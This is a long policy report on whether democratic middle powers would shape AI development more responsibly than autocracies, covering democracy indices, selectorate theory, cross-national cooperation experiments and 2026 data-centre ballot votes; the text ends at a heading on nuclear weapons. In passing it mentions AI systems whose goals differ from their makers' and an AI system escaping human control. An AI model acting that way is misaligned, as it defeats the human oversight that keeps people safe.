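# Whether democracies would shape AI development more responsibly than autocracies

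## The claim and how its terms are measured

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models. Other countries can influence those models only indirectly, through the chips and machinery they supply, the markets they regulate, their diplomacy and the researchers they fund. People who work on AI policy call the more powerful of these countries middle powers. Many in the field believe AI will be safer if democratic middle powers help shape it, and more dangerous if autocracies do.

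The belief that democracies would shape AI development more responsibly than autocracies is a prediction about behaviour. It implies that regime type, the way a state chooses and constrains its rulers, helps predict how the state will act on AI. Funders already commit money based on this belief, so it should be examined like any other prediction, starting with exactly what it predicts and how anyone could check it.

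### Who makes the claim

The plainest statement of the claim is in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals that offers about $10 million in funding. According to the call, AI development is "more likely to be safe, secure, and broadly beneficial" if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted the text, and the advisers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the governance researchers Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager. Hazell and Delaney expect the first AI systems able to automate AI research within a decade, almost certainly in the US or China. They argue that other countries still matter as suppliers of chips, independent testers of models, and neutral parties who could verify an agreement between the two.

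Astralis Foundation has in mind the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs such as the EU. As evidence that such states have already helped, it cites the EU's AI Act, which set the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies; the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that other countries copied; and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that brought together scientists from the US, China and elsewhere. Including Singapore among both the countries and the examples fits poorly with a claim about democracies, because one of the leading indices classes it as an autocracy.

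Tom Davidson sets out a fuller case in an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is thinking mainly of liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He admits he is biased because he lives in the UK. He worries that American companies will build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that the US will then dominate everyone else.

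He gives six reasons for strengthening middle powers. If one country dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global, so having several strong countries is insurance. Many middle-power democracies seem sturdier to him than the American one. They would also have an interest in keeping the US a free-market democracy, because competition between AI companies keeps access cheap for foreigners and a democratic US would be a more reliable ally. Countries with different political and legal systems could try different ways of governing a society with advanced AI. Middle powers could press the US and China to pause or slow reckless development. And when several parties bargain, they tend to defend their demands by appealing to prosocial norms, so their agreements reflect their more ethical values.

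Davidson also gives equally serious reasons on the other side. More independent powers may lead to more war. Competition can drive states to race towards a dangerous technology, or to hand power to AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Bioweapons and other technologies that favour the attacker become harder to control. Alerting middle powers to what is coming could also bring superintelligence sooner.

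Most of these arguments, on both sides, are about the number of independent powers and would hold whatever their form of government. A strong Gulf monarchy, for example, would also be insurance against American failure and add a party to the bargaining. Only two of Davidson's reasons depend directly on regime type: the sturdiness of middle-power democracies and their stake in American democracy. The Astralis wording is ambiguous in the same way, since the benefit could come from the "wider range" or from its being "democratic". Evidence that having more independent powers makes AI safer would support the grant programme but would not affect the belief about democracies.

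People can want democratic middle powers to have more say without thinking they behave better, and not everyone who wants them stronger expects them to be selfless. Davidson's Forethought essay advises them to be willing to pivot to China if the US denies them frontier AI, which could ultimately mean threatening to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, one of the Astralis advisers, urges AI safety advocates to focus on these states' national interests instead of global governance.

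### Three versions of the claim

The belief comes in three versions, and evidence for one can leave another untouched.

The predictive version of the claim is that regime type predicts conduct, which requires only a correlation. It would be true even if democracies regulated AI more strictly only because they are richer. Someone who knew only the regime types of two states would still do well to bet on the democracy to regulate more strictly.

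According to the causal version, democratic institutions themselves produce the better conduct. Wealth is then a confounder, because it is associated with both regime type and conduct and can make one seem to cause the other. Testing the causal version requires comparing states that have different regimes but are similar in wealth, administrative competence and what they stand to lose from AI rules. Unlike the predictive version, it also implies that conduct should get worse when a democracy decays, even if the country stays rich.

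The middle-power version holds that democratic middle powers behave better than other states. Testing it requires comparing them with autocratic middle powers and with democratic great powers, which in practice means the United States. If democratic and autocratic middle powers behaved alike, and both behaved better than the US and China, the likelier explanation would be that their governments have little to lose from restraint because neither group hosts a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time.

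### How researchers measure regime type

Three indices dominate the field. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is an academic project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to score countries from 0 to 1 on two measures. The electoral index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of speech, media and association that make elections meaningful. The liberal component covers judicial and legislative checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the two.

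A typology built on the same data sorts states into four groups. A closed autocracy has no multiparty election for its chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy also has effective courts, an effective legislature and protected civil liberties. At the end of 2025 there were 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies.

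At Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, outside analysts assess 208 countries and territories, expert advisers vet their conclusions, and the final scores are a consensus among the analysts, advisers and staff, according to its *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Each country or territory is scored out of 100 and classed as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of The Economist Group, publishes a third measure. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) rates 167 countries and territories out of 10 on electoral process, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. A score above 8 makes a country a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime and anything lower an authoritarian regime, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*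 (2026).

The table sets the V-Dem figures from Nord and colleagues beside the ratings from EIU. All of them describe 2025.

| State | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | V-Dem electoral index | V-Dem liberal component | V-Dem regime type | EIU category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | Liberal democracy | Full democracy |
| Canada | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | Electoral democracy | Full democracy (9.08) |
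| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy (7.65) |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy |
| India | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy (6.96) |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian |

The indices agree about the lowest-ranked countries but disagree about Singapore and India, which are in the middle. EIU counts both as democracies, while V-Dem counts both as autocracies. EIU ranks India 47th in the world and V-Dem ranks it 105th. The choice of index affects the claim about AI, because the Singapore Consensus supports the claim under EIU's labels, but under V-Dem's it is an example of an autocracy doing what democracies are supposed to do.

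V-Dem and EIU rank some leading democracies very differently. France is 9th for V-Dem and 26th for EIU, while Canada is 23rd for V-Dem and 9th for EIU. V-Dem classes Canada and the UK (0.69) as electoral democracies, outside its top group, although people readily name both as model liberal democracies. Nord and colleagues flag both classifications as uncertain, meaning that the margin of error would also allow the higher label. V-Dem classes Japan as a liberal democracy, although its combined score of 0.73 is 0.01 below Canada's. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between the types arbitrary and warn that countries on either side of a line may be much alike. The underlying scores are therefore safer evidence than the labels for countries near a boundary.

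On change over time, the indices disagree most about the United States. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 during 2025, a drop of 18 per cent of the scale, and it lost the liberal democracy status it had held for over 50 years. EIU lowered its score by 0.2 points out of 10, or 2 per cent of the scale. Freedom House lowered it by 3 points out of 100, to 81, and still rates the country Free. All three show a decline, but anyone testing whether a decaying democracy behaves worse over AI will find a very large change in regime in V-Dem's data and a small one in the other two.

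### Governance quality and civil liberties

Governance quality means how competent and honest a state's administration is and how closely it follows the law, whether or not the state is democratic. It needs its own measure because it is the most obvious alternative to democracy as an explanation for responsible AI development. A government may regulate AI well because voters can remove it, or because its civil servants are good regulators.

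The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, the usual tool, rate government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption separately from "voice and accountability", the dimension closest to democracy. The democracy indices also score their components separately. EIU gives the United States 8.24 for civil liberties but 5.71 for functioning of government, the country's lowest score on that item since the index began. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* lists separate scores for political rights and civil liberties, which add up to the total.

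Singapore is the clearest example in V-Dem's figures of the separation between constraints on government and competitive elections. Its liberal component is 0.77, slightly above the American 0.75, but its electoral score is only 0.43, against 0.74. V-Dem's experts judge courts, laws and limits on officials to be about as strong in Singapore, an electoral autocracy, as in the United States. Singapore should handle AI about as well as the United States if good conduct depends on such constraints, and worse if it depends on competitive elections.

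The headline scores are risky to use for this purpose because they partly measure how well a state is governed. EIU and Freedom House both count the functioning of government as part of democracy, and V-Dem's liberal component includes the rule of law. A study that found a correlation between democracy on these measures and careful AI policy might only have found that well-run states make careful policy. Even without this overlap, democracy and good administration are hard to separate. EIU reports a strong correlation between its democracy scores and low operating risk for businesses, a rough proxy for orderly administration. The exceptions it names are China and the Gulf states, where operating risk is low despite very little democracy. Attempts to distinguish the causal version of the claim from its alternatives depend heavily on such exceptions, which are scarce.

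### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have traditionally defined middle powers in one of two ways. The first is by capability, as states that rank below the great powers and above the small ones in wealth, population or military strength. This definition is easy to apply and does not depend on how states behave, but the results depend on the cutoffs. A rule that admitted only states ranked between 10th and 50th by size of economy would exclude Japan, Germany, the UK and France, which are in the top ten.

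Other scholars define middle powers by behaviour. In the 1990s they studied countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia, and treated their habits of working through international institutions, mediating in conflicts and promoting shared norms as the defining features of a middle power. This definition makes the claim about AI untestable. If a state must support shared rules to be a middle power, then middle powers support shared rules by definition. A government of the right size that sold surveillance tools to any buyer and boycotted every treaty would not count as a counterexample, because it would not qualify as a middle power. The states in the original studies were also rich and democratic, so the definition tends to include democracy as well.

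A third definition, based on a state's place in the AI industry, is the one that fits the question. Here a middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that hosts no developer of the most capable models. The definition doesn't depend on regime type or conduct, so the United Arab Emirates qualifies on the same terms as Canada. The boundary is unclear in at least one case, the UK. A reader of Davidson's Forethought essay pointed out that DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's leading models, remains a UK-registered company. The UK still usually counts as a middle power because DeepMind's owner and much of the computing power it depends on are American. Whether middle powers have enough leverage to matter is a separate question from how they would use it.

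### Signs of prosocial conduct

"Safe" and "responsible" are too vague to check. "Prosocial conduct" is narrower and means accepting a burden or a limit on oneself to reduce risks or harms to others, including people abroad. Five kinds of public act are evidence of it, but each has a similar-looking version that imposes little burden.

| Sign | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on a state's own developers | A law with penalties that reaches a domestic champion, a home company the government wants to protect | A voluntary pledge, or a law that bites only on foreign companies |
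| Openness about incidents | Prompt official disclosure, including failures of the government's own systems | Disclosure after journalists or courts force it |
| Restraint in surveillance and weapons | Forgoing a system or an export that the state could build, use or sell | Renouncing a system it could not build |
| Support for shared rules | Ratifying an agreement that constrains the state itself | Hosting a summit or voting for a text without obligations |
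| Spending on safety research | Public money for work that other countries can use | General AI subsidies under a safety label |

The two columns differ in how much of a burden the actor takes on, and the three achievements that Astralis Foundation cites vary by that standard. The AI Act is binding law, but its burden on Europe depends on how far it reaches European companies. The UK institute required public money and staff. Convening scientists in Singapore was useful, but it was probably inexpensive and bound nobody.

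Two of the signs also overlap with the indices. Freedom from intrusive surveillance is close to being a civil liberty, so a finding that democracies watch their own citizens less would partly repeat what the indices already measure. A fairer test is what a state sells abroad or does to foreigners. Openness has a similar problem. A free press uncovers more incidents, so a long public record of AI failures may reflect good journalism, and the short record of an autocracy may be very weak evidence about its AI.

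### The cases

Most democracies on the Astralis list are also wealthy, have capable administrations and have no frontier AI developer. Counting responsible actions across the list therefore cannot show which of these four factors matters. Eight cases separate the factors as far as the available countries allow, but they are too few to estimate the size of any effect worldwide.

The report first examines earlier dangerous technologies, because their record is long enough to compare what governments signed with what they later did. It then surveys AI rules and company commitments in twenty middle powers, to avoid picking only flattering examples. The UK and Canada are rich democracies with a reputation for leadership on AI safety but no binding law to match it. France and Germany are also rich democracies, but they have domestic AI companies that the EU's rules could affect, so their stake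 in regulation differs while their type of government is roughly the same.

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are the reverse case, since they have wealth and administrative capacity but are not liberal democracies. China and the United States both host frontier developers but score far apart on every index, so they are the best available pair for testing whether a large stake in the technology outweighs the form of government. The last two cases each examine one use of AI across many states. The surveillance case covers the companies that build and export the technology as well as the governments that buy it. The military case examines restraint where democracies, too, have strong reasons to want the weapon.

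## Why regime type might matter, and what else might

If democratic institutions cause governments to behave better over AI, then elections, newspapers or courts must somehow change what governments do. Political scientists have described several ways this can happen, mostly when writing about subjects older than AI. But wealth, capable administration and other factors that have little to do with democracy could also produce the same conduct.

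### Four ways democracy could restrain a government

Elections let voters punish a government that harms them. For the threat to work, voters have to notice the harm, blame the government, care about it more than other issues, and have an opposition that would do better. A government that expects all this has a reason to avoid the harm. Some AI harms meet these conditions better than others. When a welfare office uses a faulty model to stop people's payments, the victims know about it and whom to blame. When a government neglects a small chance of catastrophe, voters see nothing unless the catastrophe happens. A government that prevents one gets little credit, because nobody can see what it prevented.

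A free press exposes harm that officials would rather hide, often with the help of whistleblowers. Much of the important information about AI is inside private companies, so exposing harm from AI depends on whether employees can speak without being fired or sued. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* models how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. In the model, some leaders suppress freedom of assembly and information, while others try to appease potential rebels with more public goods, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government's sources of revenue may therefore affect both how free the press is and how the government behaves, which makes the press's own effect hard to isolate.

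Courts make legal limits binding in practice. A judge whom the government cannot dismiss can order a ministry to switch off a surveillance system, or uphold a fine on a politically connected company. But judges need a law or constitutional right to enforce, and many countries have few rules written for AI. People abroad often have no right to sue. Strong courts also exist outside democracies, as Singapore's scores suggest.

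Public promises can bind leaders too. A prime minister who promises to test dangerous models and then drops the tests may lose votes for breaking the promise, whatever the result of dropping them. Political scientists call this an audience cost. Foreign governments can see this risk, so they have more reason to believe the promise, which would help states negotiate a joint slowdown in AI development. However, the same risk applies to any public promise, so a leader who campaigned on winning an AI race would risk losing votes by slowing down. A new government can also abandon its predecessor's promises with little loss of votes, and sometimes gains votes by doing so.

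Elections and public promises protect only what voters care about. Courts and journalists can also protect people whom the majority ignores, including foreigners, but only where the law gives those people rights or where publicity embarrasses someone with power.

### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory formalizes the argument about elections and extends it to autocracies. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that all leaders want to stay in office and ask whose support they need. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a mass democracy it is the electorate, and in an autocracy it may be the members of the ruling party or the senior officers of the army. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest set of those people whose support keeps the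 leader in power.

The leader controls a pool of resources and can spend it on public or private goods. Public goods benefit everyone in the country. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give examples such as the rule of law, transparency, human rights and national security. Private goods, such as bribes, kickbacks and state-granted monopolies, go only to people the leader picks. The leader keeps whatever is left. A challenger then makes a competing offer, and the selectorate chooses between the two. The leader therefore has to give the coalition just enough to stop its members defecting, according to a speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*.

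Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend. If the ruler divides the money equally among the coalition's W members, each receives 1,000/W. If the ruler spends it on a public good, everyone in the country, including coalition members, receives a benefit worth 5. The members prefer the private payment when 1,000/W is greater than 5, which is when the coalition has fewer than 200 members.

| Size of winning coalition (W) | Private reward for each member | Public good's value to each member | What the members prefer |
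|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5 | Private rewards |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Private rewards |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Public good |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 5 | Public good |

In a country of ten million people, the public good would be worth 50 million units in total, compared with 1,000 for the private rewards. A ruler who depends on 20 people still chooses the private rewards, because otherwise a challenger could win those 20 people over with cash. In this example, the democratic leader and the autocrat choose different policies only because they have to satisfy different numbers of supporters, even if neither is kinder than the other.

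The size of the selectorate also affects how loyal supporters are. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new ruler's coalition, because the challenger may later find supporters he prefers. In the model, the chance of a lasting place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 100, a defector has a 10 per cent chance if the selectorate is 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is 100,000. Supporters in the larger selectorate have more to lose by defecting, so the ruler can pay them less and keep more. Many one-party states and rigged electoral systems have a large selectorate and a small coalition, since a great many people nominally take part in choosing the ruler but very few of them are essential.

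Real policies mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of defence, which protects everyone but also enriches contractors, especially when the government awards contracts to cronies instead of inviting public bids. AI spending is mixed too. A public laboratory that tests models and publishes the results is close to a public good, while a subsidy for a well-connected AI company may be mostly a private one.

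The theory has had a mixed reception. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) compare it with the record of East Asia's developmental states, whose governments directed rapid industrial growth. These cases are hard for the theory to explain because South Korea and Taiwan expanded schooling and industry under authoritarian rulers. Other political scientists have disputed the statistical tests behind the theory. Its creators conceded that they had mishandled some control variables but maintained that winning coalition size predicts which goods a government provides.

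### Why the theory stops at the border

Foreigners have no part in choosing a country's leader, so they are outside the winning coalition and, under the theory, the leader has no reason to consider benefits or harms to them. The theory predicts that a democratic government will look after its own citizens, but the belief that democracies would shape AI more responsibly requires much broader prosocial conduct.

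Suppose the ruler of the country of ten million can also spend the 1,000 units on a safety measure worth 4 to every person in the world. The measure would benefit about eight billion people and be worth more than 30 billion units in total, compared with 50 million for the original public good. A democratic leader still chooses the original public good, because each supporter gets 5 from it and only 4 from the safety measure. An autocrat with a coalition of 100 chooses neither and gives each member 10.

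If the original public good is unavailable, the leader must choose between the safety measure and private rewards. Supporters prefer the safety measure when W is above 250, because 1,000/W is then less than 4. The democrat therefore chooses the safety measure, while the autocrat still gives supporters private rewards. Democracies can thus protect the world as a by-product of protecting themselves. This is an advantage for risks that their citizens share, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone release a pathogen. Even then, a country that benefits from other countries' restraint is tempted to leave it to them.

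The advantage disappears when citizens gain from something that hurts foreigners. Selling surveillance software to a foreign police force brings in jobs and tax revenue, and the people under surveillance cannot vote in the seller's elections. National security is an even bigger problem for the belief that democracies would shape AI more responsibly, because in this theory it is a public good. A leader with a large coalition has more reason than an autocrat to provide it, and voters who fear a rival may see a lead in military AI as part of that security.

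The gap would close if voters cared about foreigners. A policy that harmed people abroad would then make supporters at home feel worse off, and the leader would have to take that into account. Researchers have tested whether people in democracies do care more about foreigners.

### Rival explanations

Wealth is the simplest alternative explanation to regime type. Rich countries can pay for regulators, testing laboratories and long negotiations, and their citizens are freer to worry about distant risks. But the link between wealth and restraint is uncertain. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could protect themselves privately or contribute to a solution that protected everyone. Those who started with more money contributed proportionally less to the shared solution, whether their advantage came from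 luck or merit. The shared solution often failed, which left poorer participants unprotected. Rich states might similarly build defences against misuse of AI for themselves and leave other countries exposed.

Good governance could produce careful AI policy even without elections. An honest and skilled civil service can write rules that work, inspect companies and notice failures early. Its officials may also want to protect their reputation among regulators in other countries. But competent officials can use the same skills to pursue whatever goals the ruler sets, including surveillance as well as safety.

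Wealth, governance and democracy are hard to separate in data on cooperation. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) paired more than 50,000 people in 125 countries with strangers from their own country. Each person could cooperate at a personal cost, and if both did, the researchers gave money to a climate charity. The benefit therefore went mostly to distant people, much as it would with restraint over AI. Overall, 69 per cent cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent.

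Cooperation was higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between the national rate and the logarithm of GDP per head. It was also higher in countries that scored better on the World Bank's governance indicators. An increase of one standard deviation in government effectiveness was associated with 0.54 of a standard deviation more cooperation. The figure was 0.50 for the rule of law and 0.48 for voice and accountability, the indicator closest to democracy. Voice and accountability had the weakest association of the six indicators, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Each comparison used only one indicator, so the results cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of effective government or the other indicators.

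Alliance with the United States is another possible explanation. The UK, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are all treaty allies that depend on American military power and buy American chips and AI services. Their AI policies may resemble one another because they all respond to American policy. If so, they should support safety agreements when the American government does and lose interest when it does not. A change in American policy is a useful test, because it alters the pressure on allies without changing their own institutions. The explanation could also cover Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have close defence ties with the United States but no alliance treaty.

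A government with no frontier developer to protect has less to lose from strict AI rules. If it regulates only foreign companies, it risks higher prices or later access to new models, but no domestic company loses its lead. The rules may even help local firms by burdening their foreign competitors. If this explains a government's strictness, its rules should loosen once they threaten a frontier developer of its own.

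Short electoral horizons work against democracies. An elected leader who slows AI development pays the economic cost before the next election, while most of the benefit may arrive under someone else. A secure autocrat can expect to still be in office when the benefit comes, and may also be cautious out of self-interest, for fear of losing control to AI. Selectorate theory supports part of this argument, since leaders who depend on a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate can stay in power more easily. But a long horizon only helps if the ruler wants to use it for the public, and an autocrat who expects a coup within a year has a shorter horizon than most prime ministers.

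### Are people in democracies warier of AI?

Elections can make a government careful about AI only if voters want it to be careful. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) examined whether people in more democratic countries are warier of AI. They matched each country's EIU democracy score with its average responses to a KPMG online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

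The survey provided three measures. Acceptance is how much people approve of the use of AI. Perceived trustworthiness combines answers to nine questions, such as whether AI systems are accurate and safe to use. Trust combines answers to seven questions about how willing people are to rely on AI and share information with it.

For each measure, Kiss and Rosa-García first looked at the democracy score alone. They then added population characteristics: the share of women, average age, education and GDP per head. In a third version they replaced these with AI literacy, meaning people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and whether they had any training. The last version included everything. The table shows how much each measure changes with each extra point on the EIU's ten-point democracy scale. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

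| Measure | Democracy alone | With population and income | With AI literacy | With all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | (−0.034) | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | (−0.093) | −0.051 | (−0.044) |

People in more democratic countries are warier on all three measures, but the controls remove 60 to 75 per cent of the original link. With all the controls, a democracy score five points higher, roughly the difference between Canada and an authoritarian state, goes with answers 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Canada scores 1.43 points above the United States, so the estimate implies that Canadians' acceptance of AI would be less than a tenth of a point lower, which could hardly explain a difference in policy.

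The pattern is fairly stable. It persists when Kiss and Rosa-García leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they measure democracy with Freedom House or V-Dem scores instead. It also persists with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so recent damage by AI to democracy in places that welcome it cannot fully explain the pattern. Still, 47 countries is a small sample for a regression with this many controls, online panels may represent some populations badly, and a comparison at a single point in time cannot establish a cause.

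The explanations that Kiss and Rosa-García suggest also reflect less well on democratic accountability than the numbers might seem to. People who live with opaque government decisions may get used to them and accept opaque machines more easily. They may defer to authority, or defend the system they live under. Any of these would make citizens of autocracies more accepting without making citizens of democracies more vigilant. Some respondents in autocracies may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

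### From wariness to votes on data centres

American voters had an unusually direct chance to act on their doubts on 3 November 2026. They decided 41 local ballot measures in ten states that would restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC for the count and Bloomberg for the finding that only one town out of dozens voted in favour of data centres.

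The result is good evidence that elections can restrain the AI industry when voters feel the harm. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution, and adds that Black environmental organisers had fought over these problems for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports similar concerns about electricity costs and land use, and a wish for local control. The votes concerned harms to the voters themselves, not how developers should test dangerous models or what AI might do to people in other countries.

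Selectorate theory predicts this pattern. Local residents formed the winning coalition, and they got protection for themselves. The effect on everyone else is unclear. Fewer data centres might slow AI development slightly, which some safety advocates would welcome. But a company that can't build in one town can build in another, or in a country where residents have no vote on it.

Ballot measures also bypass politicians, so they are weak evidence of whether elected governments share their voters' doubts. In Texas, public opposition did at least reach candidates' platforms. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that the senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called on her opponent to halt construction until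 the legislature could pass restrictions.

These were campaign positions, and the new officials had not yet had a chance to turn them into law. An elected government had also created the exemption they objected to. Texas had competitive elections both when its politicians subsidised data centres and when its voters turned against them. Growing public anger changed the politics, and elections gave politicians a reason to respond to it. That anger may come too late for risks that have not yet affected voters as directly as higher electricity bills.

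### Generosity across borders

Voters who cared about foreigners could still make a democracy considerate towards them. Several research groups have measured such concern by asking people in many countries to share money with others.

In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues at the University of Cologne ran a sharing task with 6,182 people in 25 countries in autumn 2023. Each participant divided an experimental currency between themselves and another person, knowing only that person's nationality. They made six choices for each of the 25 nationalities, each time picking from nine possible divisions. The researchers converted these choices into an angle between −16 and 61 degrees, with higher numbers meaning more concern for the other person. They paid out one randomly chosen decision per participant in local currency, so being generous could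 cost participants real money.

Almost 90 per cent of participants shared more with compatriots than with foreigners, according to *People like to share*, the University of Cologne's summary of the results. People in countries with stable and reliable institutions shared more in general, and people from wealthier countries shared more with people from poorer ones. Participants gave less when their country and the recipient's had a history of conflict. They were least generous to people from the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

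Governments whose citizens were generous to each other in the experiment also tended to vote alike in the UN General Assembly. Public feeling might therefore influence foreign policy, but a government's quarrels could equally influence how its citizens feel. The institutional effect concerns reliability and stability, which autocracies can also have, so it supports governance quality as an explanation at least as much as it supports democracy.

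*Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) examines how living under democracy affects universalism. About 64,000 people in 60 countries divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people, such as a friend and a stranger, or a compatriot and a foreigner. The researchers call people universalist if they treat the two alike. To isolate the effect of democracy, they compared people of different ages in the same country, who have spent different amounts of their lives under it. A Spaniard born in 1940, for example, has had a very different experience of government from one born in 1990.

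People with more experience of democracy treated strangers who were fellow citizens more fairly. On a scale where 50 means an equal split, a lifetime under the most democratic institutions rather than the least democratic was associated with about 4 more points. When the strangers were foreigners, the increase was about 2 points with all the controls, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second test compared migrants who live in the same country but come from more and less democratic ones, and it also found a clear link for fellow citizens and none for foreigners.

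The estimates for foreigners are imprecise, and in the comparison of age groups the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error, so democracy may still have a modest effect on attitudes to foreigners. Cappelen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this effect would be weaker because democracy mostly changes how people deal with their fellow citizens. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist, which counts against wealth as an explanation too.

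Other experiments confirm that favouring compatriots is common under every kind of government. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked 18,411 people how much of a small endowment they would pass to a partner, and doubled whatever was passed on. In most countries the money was hypothetical. People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners and strangers in all 42 places, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The size of the difference had no detectable link with the rule of law or government effectiveness.

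The preference for compatriots was almost as strong in China (0.38 standard deviations) as in Canada (0.40). It was weaker in Singapore (0.26), the United States (0.23) and the UK (0.17). Overall, Canadians gave away about 45 per cent of the endowment and Chinese participants about 36 per cent, so the two populations differed much more in general generosity than in favouritism.

*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* also reports favouritism in every country studied, but finds it less uniform, with substantial differences in strength between countries. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Neither found a pattern specific to democracies.

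People who favour compatriots are not usually hostile to everyone else. In six cross-national datasets that Otten's *Reply to Xiao and Imada* (2026) draws on, people who were generous to their own group also tended to be generous to outsiders, though somewhat less so. But this holds when helping one group does not hurt the other. When it does, Otten notes, kindness within a group can go together with hostility outside it. Safety research that anyone can use helps one country without hurting others. But in a race for military or economic dominance through AI, helping one country hurts its rivals, so voters' concern for one another may make their government less considerate abroad.

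### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about the cases. The last column covers the cases that compare many states: earlier dangerous technologies, the twenty middle powers, surveillance and military AI.

| Explanation | UK and Canada | France and Germany | UAE and Singapore | China and the United States | Comparisons of many states |
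|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic accountability | Binding limits and openness about failures | Firm rules even for domestic companies | Weaker limits, with Singapore closer to democracies if courts matter most | More restraint in the US, declining as its democracy weakens | Democracies accept more limits and keep them better |
| Selectorate theory, with voters indifferent to foreigners | Protection for citizens, less for people abroad | Strict rules on harms at home, looser ones on exports | Benefits for a small group of supporters before the public | More care for the public in the US, but strong pressure to win a race | Democracies limit surveillance at home but still sell it, and want weapons that protect them |
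| Wealth | Careful policy | Careful policy | Policy as careful as in rich democracies | More care in the US, which is richer per person | Rich states act alike whatever their regime |
| Governance quality | Well-designed rules that officials enforce | Well-designed rules that officials enforce | Singapore matches or exceeds many democracies | Conduct depends on the competence of each administration | Well-run states keep commitments whatever their regime |
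| Alliance with the US | Policy moves with Washington's | Policy moves partly with Washington's | Policy moves with Washington's where they need American chips or protection | No direct prediction | States divide by alliance more than by regime |
| No frontier developer to protect | Restraint while it is cheap | Softer rules where domestic companies would pay | Restraint until their own AI companies matter more | Both resist costly limits | States support bans on what they cannot build |
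| Short electoral horizons | Action on visible harms, delay on distant risks | Action on visible harms, delay on distant risks | More long-term planning if rulers feel secure | China does more than the US about distant risks | Democracies neglect slow or unlikely dangers |

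## How democracies and autocracies handled earlier dangerous technologies

Governments have already faced choices about technologies that can harm people far beyond their borders. They decided whether to build nuclear and biological weapons, whether to give up landmines, how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and who should get vaccines first in a pandemic. Their record can provide a starting estimate of how much regime type matters. Evidence on AI can then raise or lower that estimate.

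### Nuclear weapons

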